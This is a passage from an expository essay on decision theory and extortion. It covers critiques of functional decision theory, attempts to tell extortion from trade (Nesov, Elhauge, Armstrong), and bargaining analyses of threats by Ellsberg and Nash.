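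They add that Fiona wouldn't want to switch to CDT even then, because she thinks a procedure that switched at that point would attract more blackmail. This shows that her theory is stable by its own standards, but it doesn't give someone who rejects those standards a reason to adopt them.

### The bomb

William MacAskill, a moral philosopher, pressed the same objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a case without a blackmailer. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, simulated her and put the bomb there only because the simulation indicated that she would take the right-hand box. The predictor left a note saying so.

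Under FDT, the person takes the bomb. If her decision procedure returned "left", the simulation almost certainly did too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. On average, this policy does better unless dying is worse for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the basic principle that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most utility. By the same principle, Donald should pay if he is certain that refusing will ruin him and paying will cost $1. So no theory can satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs and also have a target refuse a threat he is certain about, unless he values refusing for its own sake.

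Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, answered in the comments that we should measure expected utility using the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees anything. On this view, someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now says the bet was foolish. Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it and judge them on how they do in that whole process. In game-theoretic terms, he wants the best strategy for the whole game, while the causal theorist also wants that strategy to be best from each later point onward, as in backward induction.

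The gambler can't take back his stake, though, while the target can still pay. Demski could reply that nobody would accept bets from someone known to withdraw losing bets. But this is a reason to be someone who doesn't withdraw, and the critics already agree that being someone who refuses is useful.

MacAskill also objected to Demski's measure. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. Judged by your earlier beliefs, it seems you should still choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by those earlier beliefs is to eat whichever you turn out to like. His agents use what they learn, and they differ from ordinary agents only where something, such as a predictor, has responded to what they would do on learning it.

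Another defence is that the person looking at the bomb or the demand may exist only as part of the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein also used this defence for the market virus. The LessWrong commenter dxu made this reply to Schwarz, who answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, adds that the simulation needn't be conscious, and that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to save money for the person it was simulating.

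Wei Dai partly agrees with the critics. He points out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the predictor never checked what the person would do on seeing one, and even under UDT she should take the right-hand box. If it did see a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself would reason that taking the left-hand box kills her if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, so she too would pay the $100 for the right-hand box. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai thinks this may be a defect in a theory for humans, but he sees little reason to build an AI with such selfish values.

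### Supposing that the procedure refuses

Schwarz also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often describe the calculation as if the FDT agent were asking what would happen if she performed each act. Most of the value of "refuse" comes from a world in which Stormy stays quiet and Donald has nothing to refuse. Refusing is therefore evaluated mostly by a scenario in which he doesn't refuse, even though it is trivially true that if he were to refuse, he would refuse. Schwarz recommends no longer describing what would happen if the agent acted, and saying instead that the agent supposes FDT to have a certain output for a certain problem.

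That matches the published equation, but it brings back the problem of logical counterfactuals, and Schwarz finds two more difficulties. First, an agent who supposes a false output presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail the true output. Her probabilities are then incoherent, because she is certain of some premises but not of what follows from them. Second, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, carries over to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

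The other difficulty is whether the agent can imagine changing one output while keeping the rest. If Donald can't imagine his procedure refusing Stormy without also imagining it refusing his grocer, he might pay her because he needs to buy food. FDT would then have him choose an act in one problem for the benefits of a different act in another. Schwarz suggests that Donald could instead suppose that he is the kind of agent who refuses in this situation. This is at least possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares want the supposition to be about the procedure he actually uses.

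MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute different things if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same thing in a different notation if it means "positive". Whether a predictor is running Donald's algorithm would likewise depend on how someone interpreted its states. Many predictors also don't run the agent's algorithm at all. A predictor who knew that Scots tend to take one box and the English two could beat chance in Newcomb's Problem from nationality alone, and MacAskill expects an FDT agent to treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes.

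Demski accepts that an agent might reasonably take both boxes against such a crude predictor. He also admits that the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals is a serious problem. But he doubts that CDT avoids it, because a causal agent in a world that follows mathematical laws would ultimately have to reason about mathematical suppositions too.

### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case on which agents do better, and that depends on whom one counts. Among people who have been threatened, those who pay do better, but if one also counts people who were never threatened, those who would refuse can do better. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents got into them, but admits he can't prove this test is the right one.

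Schwarz also describes a case where FDT agents seem to do worse on either count. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery, so he follows FDT and has children. His own disposition didn't cause his birth, but he treats his birth as a result of his choice because he imagines changing what FDT recommends to everyone who follows it. James objected that the father's existence didn't depend on the choice in the same way, so the father can't have faced the same problem. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some reason to believe that he did.

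Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, much as Yudkowsky had limited his to decision-determined ones, but they can't yet define the class precisely. A game could respond only to acts and still make Fiona lose every time, by punishing anyone who acts as she would. In a 2022 post, Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon gives the million to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair because it punishes an agent for what she would choose in another problem. Schwarz thinks it is no more far-fetched than Newcomb's Problem, and concludes that nobody can say which disposition pays better without knowing more about the world.

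### Acts, dispositions and commitments

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. In his view, CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, much as the rule about checkmate determines who has won a chess game. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which way of deciding would earn an agent the most over a lifetime, which is closer to asking what advice helps a player win, such as not bringing the queen out too early. FDT is therefore "not playing the same game". MacAskill would apply the causal standard to everything, including acts, rules and character. By that standard, Donald should be the sort of person who refuses blackmail, but if Stormy threatens him anyway, this disposition will lead him to refuse when he should pay.

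The dispute over acts also disappears if TDT and its successors are theories of commitment. Binding oneself against blackmail in advance is worthwhile, so a person could make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. From then on he would act much as an FDT agent does. CDT would still determine which act is best, and the other theories would determine what the commitment covers. If Donald had made this commitment, he could admit that paying would be better for him and still refuse, without claiming any influence over the past.

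A prior commitment makes refusal easier to understand, but it doesn't help Donald if he never made one or can't keep it. Someone may get up early because he resolved to the night before, but taking the box with the bomb in it would require far more resolve. A commitment also comes too late against a threatener who predicted Donald's behavior from what he was like before he made it, as in Retro Blackmail. And he would still need to know which threats depend on his policy, so the problem of logical counterfactuals remains.

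Demski thinks the best decision procedure should choose the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. Like Yudkowsky, he objects to CDT because agents who follow it would often choose a different procedure for future problems. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this assumes what is in dispute, since a useful disposition can produce irrational acts.

For extortion, a theory of policies is the most useful kind. Stormy decides whether to write by predicting how Donald would respond to her threat, which depends on his policy. Evaluating the act alone gives a purely self-interested Donald no way to deter her, because Guaranteed Payoffs requires him to pay once he is certain of the consequences. Evaluating the agent's design would require knowing which predictors, blackmailers and punishers the agent will meet. A theory of policies needs only the probabilities before the threat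 and an account of how the threatener's choice depends on the target's. But the agent must keep following the theory after the letter comes, because Stormy can also predict whether Donald would recalculate at that point and pay.

Schwarz would get Donald to refuse by changing what he wants. If Donald is proud enough to prefer taking Stormy down with him, refusing is the best act under CDT, and she has no reason to threaten him. Suppose she demands $1,000, exposure is as bad for him as losing $10,000, and giving in would hurt his pride as much as losing a further $9,500. He refuses, because paying would be as bad for him as losing $10,500. If exposure were as bad as losing $50,000, he would pay. Unlike an FDT agent, he would also refuse a blackmailer who threatened everybody regardless of how they would respond. James objected that this approach blurs the line between an agent's goals and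 its strategy for reaching them. Donald's pride would also have to be hurt by paying Stormy but not by paying his grocer.

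## The noisy neighbour: telling extortion from trade

Donald can refuse Stormy and still buy food only if he can tell her proposal from the grocer's, and he may not be able to do that from the terms alone. In a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, one participant imagined asking a noisy neighbour to turn his music down, which the neighbour will do for $10. In one version the neighbour loves loud music and is sorry to have disturbed anyone, and in the other he plays it so that people will pay him to stop. The participant called the first proposal a trade and the second extortion.

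Call the music lover Hugo and the other man Rex, and suppose that Clara lives next door. An evening of noise is as bad for her as losing $30. Hugo gets $4 worth of pleasure from it, whereas Rex dislikes it and would pay $2 to avoid it. Either man will keep playing if she refuses. Clara's payoffs are:

| | Clara pays | Clara refuses | He has no way of charging her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo, who likes loud music | −$10 | −$30 | −$30 |
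| Rex, who plays it for the money | −$10 | −$30 | $0 |

Each of her two options is worth the same whichever man she is dealing with. The cases differ only in the last column, which describes an evening that is no longer possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about "your money or your life", which might come from a robber or a company selling a life-saving drug.

Suppose that Rex can foresee whether Clara would pay, and doesn't bother to play if she wouldn't. Her losses per evening then depend on her policy:

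| Clara's policy | Loss with Hugo | Loss with Rex |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | $30 | $0 |
| Pay whenever paying is the better option | $10 | $10 |
| Pay Hugo and refuse Rex | $10 | $0 |

If she refuses everyone, she loses a good bargain with Hugo, but always taking the better option makes her worth extorting. Suppose she can't tell neighbours like Hugo from those like Rex, and a share *h* of them are like Hugo. Refusing then loses her 30*h* dollars on average and paying loses her 10, so paying is better if more than a third are like Hugo. But once she is known to pay, other neighbours have a reason to behave like Rex.

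### Nesov's default

In 2010 Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, tried to work out what the word "blackmail" refers to. He started from the ordinary idea of a default, in which nobody does anything strategic. In blackmail, another person's decision leaves the target with two options that are both worse for him than the default, and one of them benefits the blackmailer. In trade, the default is the bad outcome, and a deal improves on it. If *u* is the target's utility, the two patterns are:

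- extortion: *u*(default) > *u*(pay) > *u*(refuse)
- trade: *u*(pay) > *u*(refuse) ≥ *u*(default)

For Clara and Rex the figures are 0 > −10 > −30. For Clara and Hugo they are −10 > −30 = −30, where the last two are equal because refusing Hugo leaves the default in place.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed nearly the same inequalities in 1975, and Stevens gave counterexamples in *Coercive Offers* (1988). A handful of beans for a cow is an offer, even if the owner would rather keep the cow. "Your money or a scolding" is a threat, even if the victim would rather have the scolding. Stevens therefore compares each option with the same action if no proposal had been made. An offer makes one option better and a threat makes one option worse, while both leave the other option unchanged.

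This works for the neighbours. If Clara gave Hugo $10 without any agreement, she would lose the money and still have the noise, a total loss of $40. Hugo's proposal reduces her loss from paying to $10 and leaves her loss from refusing at $30, so it is an offer. If she gave Rex $10 on an evening when he had no scheme, she would lose only the $10. Rex's proposal leaves that loss unchanged and raises her loss from refusing from nothing to $30, so it is a threat.

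Both accounts compare Clara's options with something that didn't happen. Once Rex has made his demand, a free and quiet evening is out of reach, and Nesov asked why it should count. Without some such standard, not blowing up your car looks the same as doing you a favour. Yet not every better world can serve as the standard. Nesov would prefer that the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity, gave him free internet access and $1,000, but that doesn't mean his internet provider is extorting him. Another participant answered that a convincing commitment to refuse would have prevented the blackmail, whereas no commitment would bring the monster into existence. Nesov asked how an agent could work that out from a description of its situation, which is the problem of logical counterfactuals again.

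### What the other party would have done anyway

One way to set the default is to ask what the other party would have done if he had nothing to gain from the target's response. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, develops this into a legal test to explain why courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements obtained by threatening to do something lawful. He calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. Otherwise it is an uncontrived warning, which gives both sides a chance to agree on something they prefer.

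A law against naming a price would give Clara a quiet evening if it stopped Rex, but if it stopped Hugo, she would still have the noise and both would lose a deal they wanted. Elhauge finds both a threat and a warning in a 2012 US Supreme Court decision on Medicaid, a health programme for people on low incomes. Congress had threatened to end states' existing Medicaid funds unless they expanded the programme. No significant faction in Congress wanted to abolish Medicaid, so this threat was contrived, and the Court struck it down. Congress also withheld new money from states that didn't expand the programme. It would never have given them that money without the expansion, so this was a warning, and the Court let it stand.

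Other writers define the default in similar ways. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that it might be what an agent would do if it were "just maximizing" its own utility. Taken literally, this doesn't help, because Rex maximises his utility by extorting Clara. It has to mean what he would do if her reaction to a threat couldn't benefit him. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition in which a threatener announces that she will do something harmful unless she gets what she wants, and the harmful act is one she would "otherwise not be interested in". This still leaves open how to evaluate "otherwise".

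An earlier version on LessWrong depended on what the other player would do if he thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. Somebody objected that this doesn't describe any particular agent, since a target who ignores incentives must still decide somehow, perhaps at random. Elhauge avoids the objection by removing the threat and leaving the target unchanged.

A threatener who enjoys the harm is a harder case. Suppose a man who loves blowing up cars demands $10,000 to spare one that is worth $15,000 to its owner. He would have blown up the car anyway, so he is giving a warning by Elhauge's test and offering a trade by Nesov's inequalities, though most people would call it extortion. The tests still lead to a sensible decision, because refusing can't deter him and paying saves the owner $5,000. She might still refuse if paying would attract threats from people who don't enjoy blowing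 up cars.

Rex could exploit this by training himself to love loud music as much as Hugo does. Each of his payoffs would then match Hugo's, and he really would play the music even with no prospect of payment. One LessWrong participant noticed that this gives people who expect to bargain with the participant himself an incentive to become sadistic, so that their threats look like offers. His answer was to consider the earlier decision to change and treat the new Rex like the original, as a wise countess would treat a baron who had rewritten his own program.

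Elhauge deals with commitments in the same way. Suppose a blackmailer bets a friend $50 that her target's secret will be out by Friday, and then writes to the target. She now has a reason to expose him whatever he does. Schelling's definition of a warning depends on the threatener's interests just before she makes the threat, so her letter is a warning. Elhauge counts it as a contrived threat, because she wouldn't have made the bet if she couldn't have used it to threaten anyone.

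Going back a step requires Clara to know Rex's history, and some histories contain no such decision. Armstrong, who wrote up the story of the countess and the baron, imagines a photographer who sells compromising pictures back to an adulterous couple. He might have caught them by accident while photographing someone else. He might work in places where lovers meet because the extra money is good. Or he may never have thought about where to work, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and have changed jobs. In that case, couples' willingness to pay explains why he is there, although he didn't choose the place for that reason. If all couples refused, photographers like him would disappear, but one couple's refusal would make almost no difference.

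### Whether the target wants such proposals

The participant who described the noisy neighbour used a different test, which was whether the person paying is glad that the other party is willing to deal. Clara is glad that Hugo is willing, because otherwise she would have to put up with the noise, but she wishes that Rex had never thought of charging her. Others pointed out that paying blackmailers gives them a reason to look for secrets, whereas paying traders gives them a reason to stock things the buyer wants.

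This suggests comparing how the target does under two reputations. A proposal is extortion if she would be better off had the other party expected her to reject it, and trade if she would be better off had he expected her to accept. It is the test closest to the reasoning in TDT and its successors, since it concerns predictions of what the target would do. But when someone on LessWrong offered a definition along these lines, other participants found that it covers far too much:

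- A man takes a hostage, and a police officer threatens to shoot him if he kills her. He would have been better off if the officer had expected him to ignore the threat.
- A woman would kick and scream if anyone snatched her purse. A thief would do better if she expected him to take it regardless and so didn't bother to resist.
- Someone who has always done all the housework tells her flatmate that she will stop unless he does half. He would have gained from a reputation for never doing any.

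In each case the supposed extortionist is protecting herself or somebody else. The test also counts some ordinary prices as extortion. If a grocer asks $3 for a loaf but would sell it for $1, a customer gains by having the grocer expect her to reject $3. His price therefore meets the definition, although the two are only disagreeing about how to split the gains from a trade.

Basing the default directly on what the target would like makes matters worse. Suppose a man's neighbour strongly disapproves of his watching television, and the man offers to give it up for a fee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a view of the philosopher Michael Gorr under which this offer is coercion. Hugo would then be as guilty as Rex. The encyclopedia's objection is that most people would also like free electricity, so a company that cuts off customers for not paying might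 count as coercing them.

The participant who came up with the purse example compared the woman in it with a child who throws tantrums in shops until his parents buy him a toy. Both cause trouble for people who don't do as they want. But the participant thought they differ because the woman has a right to what she is keeping, while the child has no right to the toy.

### Expectations and duties

If rights make the difference, the default depends partly on what people owe each other. Another suggestion, based on expectations, is that people complain of blackmail when somebody threatens to push them below a Schelling point, an outcome that everyone settles on without discussion because it stands out. Among strangers, the Schelling point is usually to leave each other alone, but it can shift. A bystander who will rescue a drowning child only for $1,000 seems to be extorting the money, even though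 the child would drown if he did nothing. Someone else gave a moral explanation, that the default is a rescue because the bystander ought to rescue her.

The answer varies more if we ask what the bystander would otherwise have done. He is extorting money if he would have jumped in anyway once he realised that nobody would pay, but selling a service if he doesn't care whether the child lives. A parent on the bank has to guess which he is doing. If losing the child would be as bad for her as losing $10 million, paying is better, even if his demand is outrageous, unless the chance that he would let the child drown is below one in 10,000.

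Nozick's best-known example also separates what people expect from what morality requires. A slave owner beats his slave every day for no reason. One day he promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat him. Nozick lets the slave's own preference decide between the two standards, and so calls it a threat. Stevens calls it an offer, though a coercive one. The moral standard is surely right for judging the owner, but it is a bad guide for the slave. The daily beatings don't depend on how he would respond to such a promise, so refusing on principle only gets him another beating.

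Laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency are similarly hard to classify. Baumann points out that they are technically extortion if a complete egoist would walk past by default. But most people benefit from such laws and so regard them as legitimate, and Baumann thinks one could also interpret the laws as a trade.

### Going out of one's way to do harm

Nesov tentatively suggested that the default might be the course of action that uses less of the resources an agent controls. Another participant suggested more simply that anything other than the default requires time, money or effort from the other person. By default, that person neither blows up your car nor gives you food. Rex clearly goes out of his way, since he plays music he doesn't like.

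In another participant's example, nineteenth-century railway companies did this too when they fitted third-class carriages with deliberately uncomfortable benches so that passengers would pay for second class. Many people resent this, but a third-class passenger is still better off than if there were no train. A threatener can also set up the harm so that it happens without further effort. The researcher acted when she released her market virus, but after that she only has to wait, so this test also depends on what happened before the demand.

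The philosopher Grant Lamond tries to do without a default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is proposing to do something *because* the recipient doesn't want it. This fits Rex but not Hugo, or a man who blows up cars because he likes explosions. Some LessWrong contributors have used a similar test, which asks whether someone acts as he does only because the result is bad according to the other party's utility function. But someone who turns down an unfair share of money to discourage the person who proposed it seems to meet that description too.

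### Armstrong's two later attempts

Armstrong put some of these ideas into a game tree in *extortion and trade negotiations*. The extortionist either leaves the default alone or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists. If she resists, he either carries out the threat or drops it. Armstrong calls this extortion when four conditions hold:

1. Her surrender is the best outcome for him.
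2. Her surrender is worse for her than the default.
3. Carrying out the threat is worse for him than dropping it, and worse than the default.
4. Carrying out the threat is worse for her than the default.

Rex meets all four conditions. Hugo meets only the first, because he would rather keep playing than stop for nothing, and Clara's refusal leaves her no worse off than the default. Armstrong includes the last condition because negotiators constantly threaten to walk away from a deal, and that alone isn't extortion. The conditions exclude the man who loves blowing up cars. They also fit the market virus badly, since the researcher can't call off the threat once she has released the virus.

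Armstrong admits that the tree is only as reliable as the default, and people argue about defaults. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans treated the absence of nuclear missiles in Cuba as the default. The Soviets thought any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. When managers want to cut pay, a union points to the company's tradition of decent wages, and the managers reply that a company in a declining industry should expect wages to decline. A negotiator who says his president is crazy and needs a concession is trying to move the default in his favour.

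Armstrong concludes that agreeing on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default once they know it. This is sensible advice for diplomats, but it doesn't tell an agent what to do when its adversary proposes the default. One reader replied that norms matter mainly because they affect what the other party would have done if he had thought extortion impossible. Armstrong agreed that this was a good definition of the default, though he expected it to be hard to evaluate honestly.

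In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong distinguishes extortion from brinksmanship, which is threatening to wreck a deal unless one gets better terms. An extortionist with twenty targets may welcome one refusal, because punishing it makes the other nineteen comply, whereas a trader who wrecks one deal frightens off his other partners. When readers asked for a precise definition, Armstrong proposed that a threat is extortion if it would be worth making even if you knew that the target would refuse and that you would have to carry it out at a loss.

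This is almost the reverse of the reasoning that protects Clara, in which Rex leaves known refusers alone. If a blackmailer spends $20 exposing one person, and this persuades even one other target to pay $100, she profits. Under Elhauge's test, her threat is still contrived, because she would expose nobody if she couldn't threaten anybody. But a reputation for refusing no longer deters her. Armstrong expects refusal to work much better with a single target and many potential extortionists, as when a government won't negotiate with terrorists.

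### Does the theory need the word?

Nesov doubted that extortion is a basic concept. He suggested that a proposal feels like blackmail when the mind recommends not cooperating, based on a calculation the person doesn't understand. On this view, the rule "don't give in to blackmail" leaves the difficult part, telling blackmail from trade, to intuition. Oesterheld and colleagues leave a similar judgment to a language model. In one of their methods, the model is given an explanation and some examples, and classifies whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money before it works out a response.

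If Nesov is right, a correct decision theory should calculate how much the target's disposition to refuse affects the chance of getting the demand, with no reference to extortion. Clara refuses Rex because his decision to play depends on whether she would pay, and she pays Hugo because his does not. The same calculation handles the cases that caused trouble for the definitions, without settling who was entitled to what in Cuba. Clara pays the man who would blow up her car regardless, and she refuses a Rex who changed his tastes because he expected her to pay. If a blackmailer punishes refusers to impress other people, she works out whether refusing still saves her anything.

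A definition could even be a weakness. If Clara refused any proposal that met a fixed list of conditions, Rex could study the list and design a proposal that just failed to meet it. The dependence may also be a matter of degree, since a threatener can be partly responding to the target and partly acting on habit. A blog post about a 2026 philosophy paper, *Are Markets Coercive?*, describes a similar problem with the word "coercion". If coercion means violating rights, ordinary market exchange is innocent by definition. If it means any restriction the state enforces, someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it. The post's author prefers to identify coercion without moral terms and then ask how much each instance matters.

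This is a good argument against building a definition of extortion into the agent's rule, but people who assess the rule still need a separate definition to test it. Otherwise a causal theorist whose agent pays Rex every evening could say that the best theory recommends paying, so Rex must be a trader. One of Nesov's critics suspected that the search for a definition was failing because people wanted one that made resistance rational, and he feared that there might be no such definition.

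Elhauge's definition is a useful check even if it is imperfect. It can be stated without knowing what any decision theory recommends, and it gives a clear answer about Mechanical Blackmail, in which a program publishes incriminating material unless the target pays. The blackmailer would never publish the material if she couldn't make a threat, so the threat is contrived however well she predicts her targets. Yet an agent that follows FDT pays her if she makes mistakes often enough. If extortion were defined as whatever FDT refuses, the same program and demand would stop being extortion when the blackmailer became slightly worse at predicting.

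## Alice's button: what bargaining theory says about threats

Game theorists who study threats have mostly asked what two people will agree to when one can hurt the other, not which threats count as extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, by Tobias Baumann, gives a simple example for comparing their answers. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about their own money. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

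Alice's threat is extortion by Elhauge's test, since she would never press the button if she couldn't use it to threaten anyone. Unless she can commit herself to pressing it, the threat is also empty, and Bob can refuse and keep his money. His decision is harder if he isn't sure whether she means it.

### Ellsberg's critical risk

The economist Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, lectured on this decision in March 1959. In the printed lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the target either resists or complies, and the threatener either accepts the result or punishes the target. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells one of Ellsberg's cases, in which an elderly woman gave a New York bank teller a note and said she would throw acid in his face. There was a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge. The teller couldn't tell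 what it was, and he handed over $3,420.

The teller didn't need to be certain that she meant it. He should comply if the probability of punishment is above *C*/*L*, where *C* is what he would lose by complying and *L* is what he would lose by being punished. Ellsberg calls this threshold the critical risk. For the target of the embarrassing letter, it is one fifth. For Bob it is 1,000/10,000, so he should pay if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that Alice will press the button.

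Alice therefore has to raise Bob's estimate above 10 percent. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would be costly. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably, put up something she forfeits if she backs down, make the target unsure what it would be rational for her to do, or seem irrational (or be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was). If Alice asked for $5,000, Bob would have to think her more likely than not to press the button, but for $1,000, seeming slightly mad might be enough.

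Complying can also cost more than the sum demanded because, as Baumann points out, giving in invites other people to make threats. If paying Alice led to four more demands of $1,000 that Bob also had to pay, complying would cost him $5,000 in total, and his critical risk would be 0.5.

Baumann also considers giving Bob a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press his button after Alice presses hers, her attack costs her $2,500 and costs him $11,000. His critical risk falls slightly, to 0.09, so he has a little more reason to pay once she has threatened him. But Alice has much less reason to threaten him, because if she has bound herself to punish a refusal, she profits on average only if the chance that he pays is above 71 percent, compared with 33 percent when he has no button.

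A causal agent would use Ellsberg's rule. The rule starts from a threat Alice has already made and Bob's estimate of what she will do, but what she does may depend on what she expects him to do. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art, outside the scope of logic.

### Nash's theory of threats

The mathematician John Nash thought logic could go further. He had already proposed a solution for two people who can gain by agreeing and who know their disagreement point, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. They should choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. When they are dividing money that both value equally, the product is largest if their gains are equal, so they split the surplus evenly.

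Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended this to cases in which the players can choose what happens if they don't agree. The game has four stages:

1. Each player chooses a threat, which is what that player will have to do if there is no agreement.
2. Each learns the other's threat.
3. Each independently demands a certain payoff.
4. If the two demands are compatible, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

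Nash assumes that something forces the players to stick to their threats and demands, and he recognised that a threat would mean little otherwise.

In the example, Alice and Bob have $20,000 between them if neither presses a button. If disagreement would leave her with *A* and him with *B*, an even split of the surplus gives her $10,000 + (*A* − *B*)/2. She therefore wants a threat that makes *A* − *B* as large as possible, even if it lowers both amounts.

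| Alice's threat | Disagreement point (Alice, Bob) | Surplus from agreeing | Settlement (Alice, Bob) | Bob pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $10,000, $10,000 | $0 | $10,000, $10,000 | $0 |
| Press the button | $9,500, $0 | $10,500 | $14,750, $5,250 | $4,750 |

So Alice commits to pressing the button if they reach no agreement, and Bob pays her $4,750, nearly five times what she asked for in Baumann's story. The payment rises by 50 cents for each dollar that pressing would cost Bob and falls by 50 cents for each dollar it would cost Alice. A threat is profitable whenever carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. Even if pressing the button cost Alice $9,000, Bob would still pay her $500.

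Bob's own button would hurt Alice by $1,000 more than it hurts him, so by the same arithmetic, having it reduces his payment by $500, to $4,250. If he had an exact copy of Alice's button, the two threats would cancel and neither would pay.

Nash's figure lies between zero, which is what Bob pays if Alice can't bind herself, and almost $10,000, which she can demand if she alone can bind herself to both the threat and a price. The baron could have demanded 99 from the countess in much the same way. In Nash's game, both players commit to their threats at the same time, and neither can name a price first.

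Even then, the rules of the game don't by themselves force Bob to pay. Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if there is no deal, and each of them demands $10,000. The demands are compatible, so both keep what they have. Alice can't gain by demanding more, because there would be no deal and she would end up with $9,500. Bob can't gain by changing his demand either. This outcome is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only their own demand. Every other division of the $20,000 that leaves Alice with at least $9,500 is also an equilibrium.

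Nash picks out one of these by supposing that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so asking for a little more brings a small risk of disagreement. When each demands $10,000, disagreement would cost Bob $10,000 and Alice only $500, so she is more willing to take the risk and he has to give way. The pressure to give way is equal only when each has $5,250 to lose. Nash also derived the solution from axioms, and his 1950 paper of the same title had already given both an axiomatic derivation and one based on a model of negotiation.

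Some economists have found the result more convincing than its foundations. Osborne and Pitchik, in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, use it because it gives a unique outcome, but they consider it a disadvantage that no well-formulated analysis of independently acting players supports the result. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, try to supply a firmer basis by formalizing a suggestion Nash made, but didn't pursue, about choosing among the equilibria. They also apply similar reasoning to games that go on indefinitely and let the players sign contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. This analysis helps explain a price war, which a firm can keep up while it negotiates. It helps less with Alice's button, because once she has pressed it, Bob has nothing left to pay her with.

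### Did Nash solve the problem?

In a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter called Perplexed argued that he did. As Perplexed read the 1953 paper, it distinguishes credible threats, which a rational person might commit to carrying out, from threats that would hurt the threatener too much. A rational target gives in to a credible threat, and a promise to resist it is itself a threat that isn't credible. According to Perplexed, announcing that one never pays changes nothing between rational players unless the announcement itself harms the person making it.

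Wei Dai replied that an AI whose algorithm refuses extortion is credibly resistant to anyone intelligent enough to work out that algorithm. But he added that the idea of credibility breaks down when all the agents reason this way, and that the problem was therefore still unsolved. Perplexed asked which issues Nash had failed to address and where his argument was flawed.

Perplexed was right that Nash's assumptions give a definite answer and make refusal costly. Suppose a machine will press the button unless Alice gets $14,750. Bob then loses everything if he insists on keeping all his money. Perplexed also reasonably objected that Dai's prediction meant little until Dai defined extortion.

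However, Nash's theory only identifies which threats are worth binding herself to, not whether Alice can bind herself. Pressing the button costs her $500 whether or not the theory counts the threat as credible. Economists who analysed a version of the threat game without commitment, played out over time, got different results from the standard ones. Repeated games in which a player might be naturally stubborn provide some support for Perplexed. In these games, a player can secure almost the share Nash's theory gives her by imitating a stubborn player who demands exactly that share and carries out her threat while she waits. But this works only if the other player takes the possibility of real stubbornness seriously and there is time to wait.

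Dai's agents don't need a machine to bind them, because their algorithms already commit them, either to punishing refusals or to refusing threats. This makes it hard to justify Nash's order of play, in which Bob learns Alice's threat before he makes his demand. If Alice had to choose her threat knowing that Bob would insist on his $10,000, she would gain nothing by committing to press the button. Before anyone can apply Nash's solution, they have to settle whose choice responds to whose. Dai identified this question, but he didn't find an error in Nash's mathematics or offer a rival solution.

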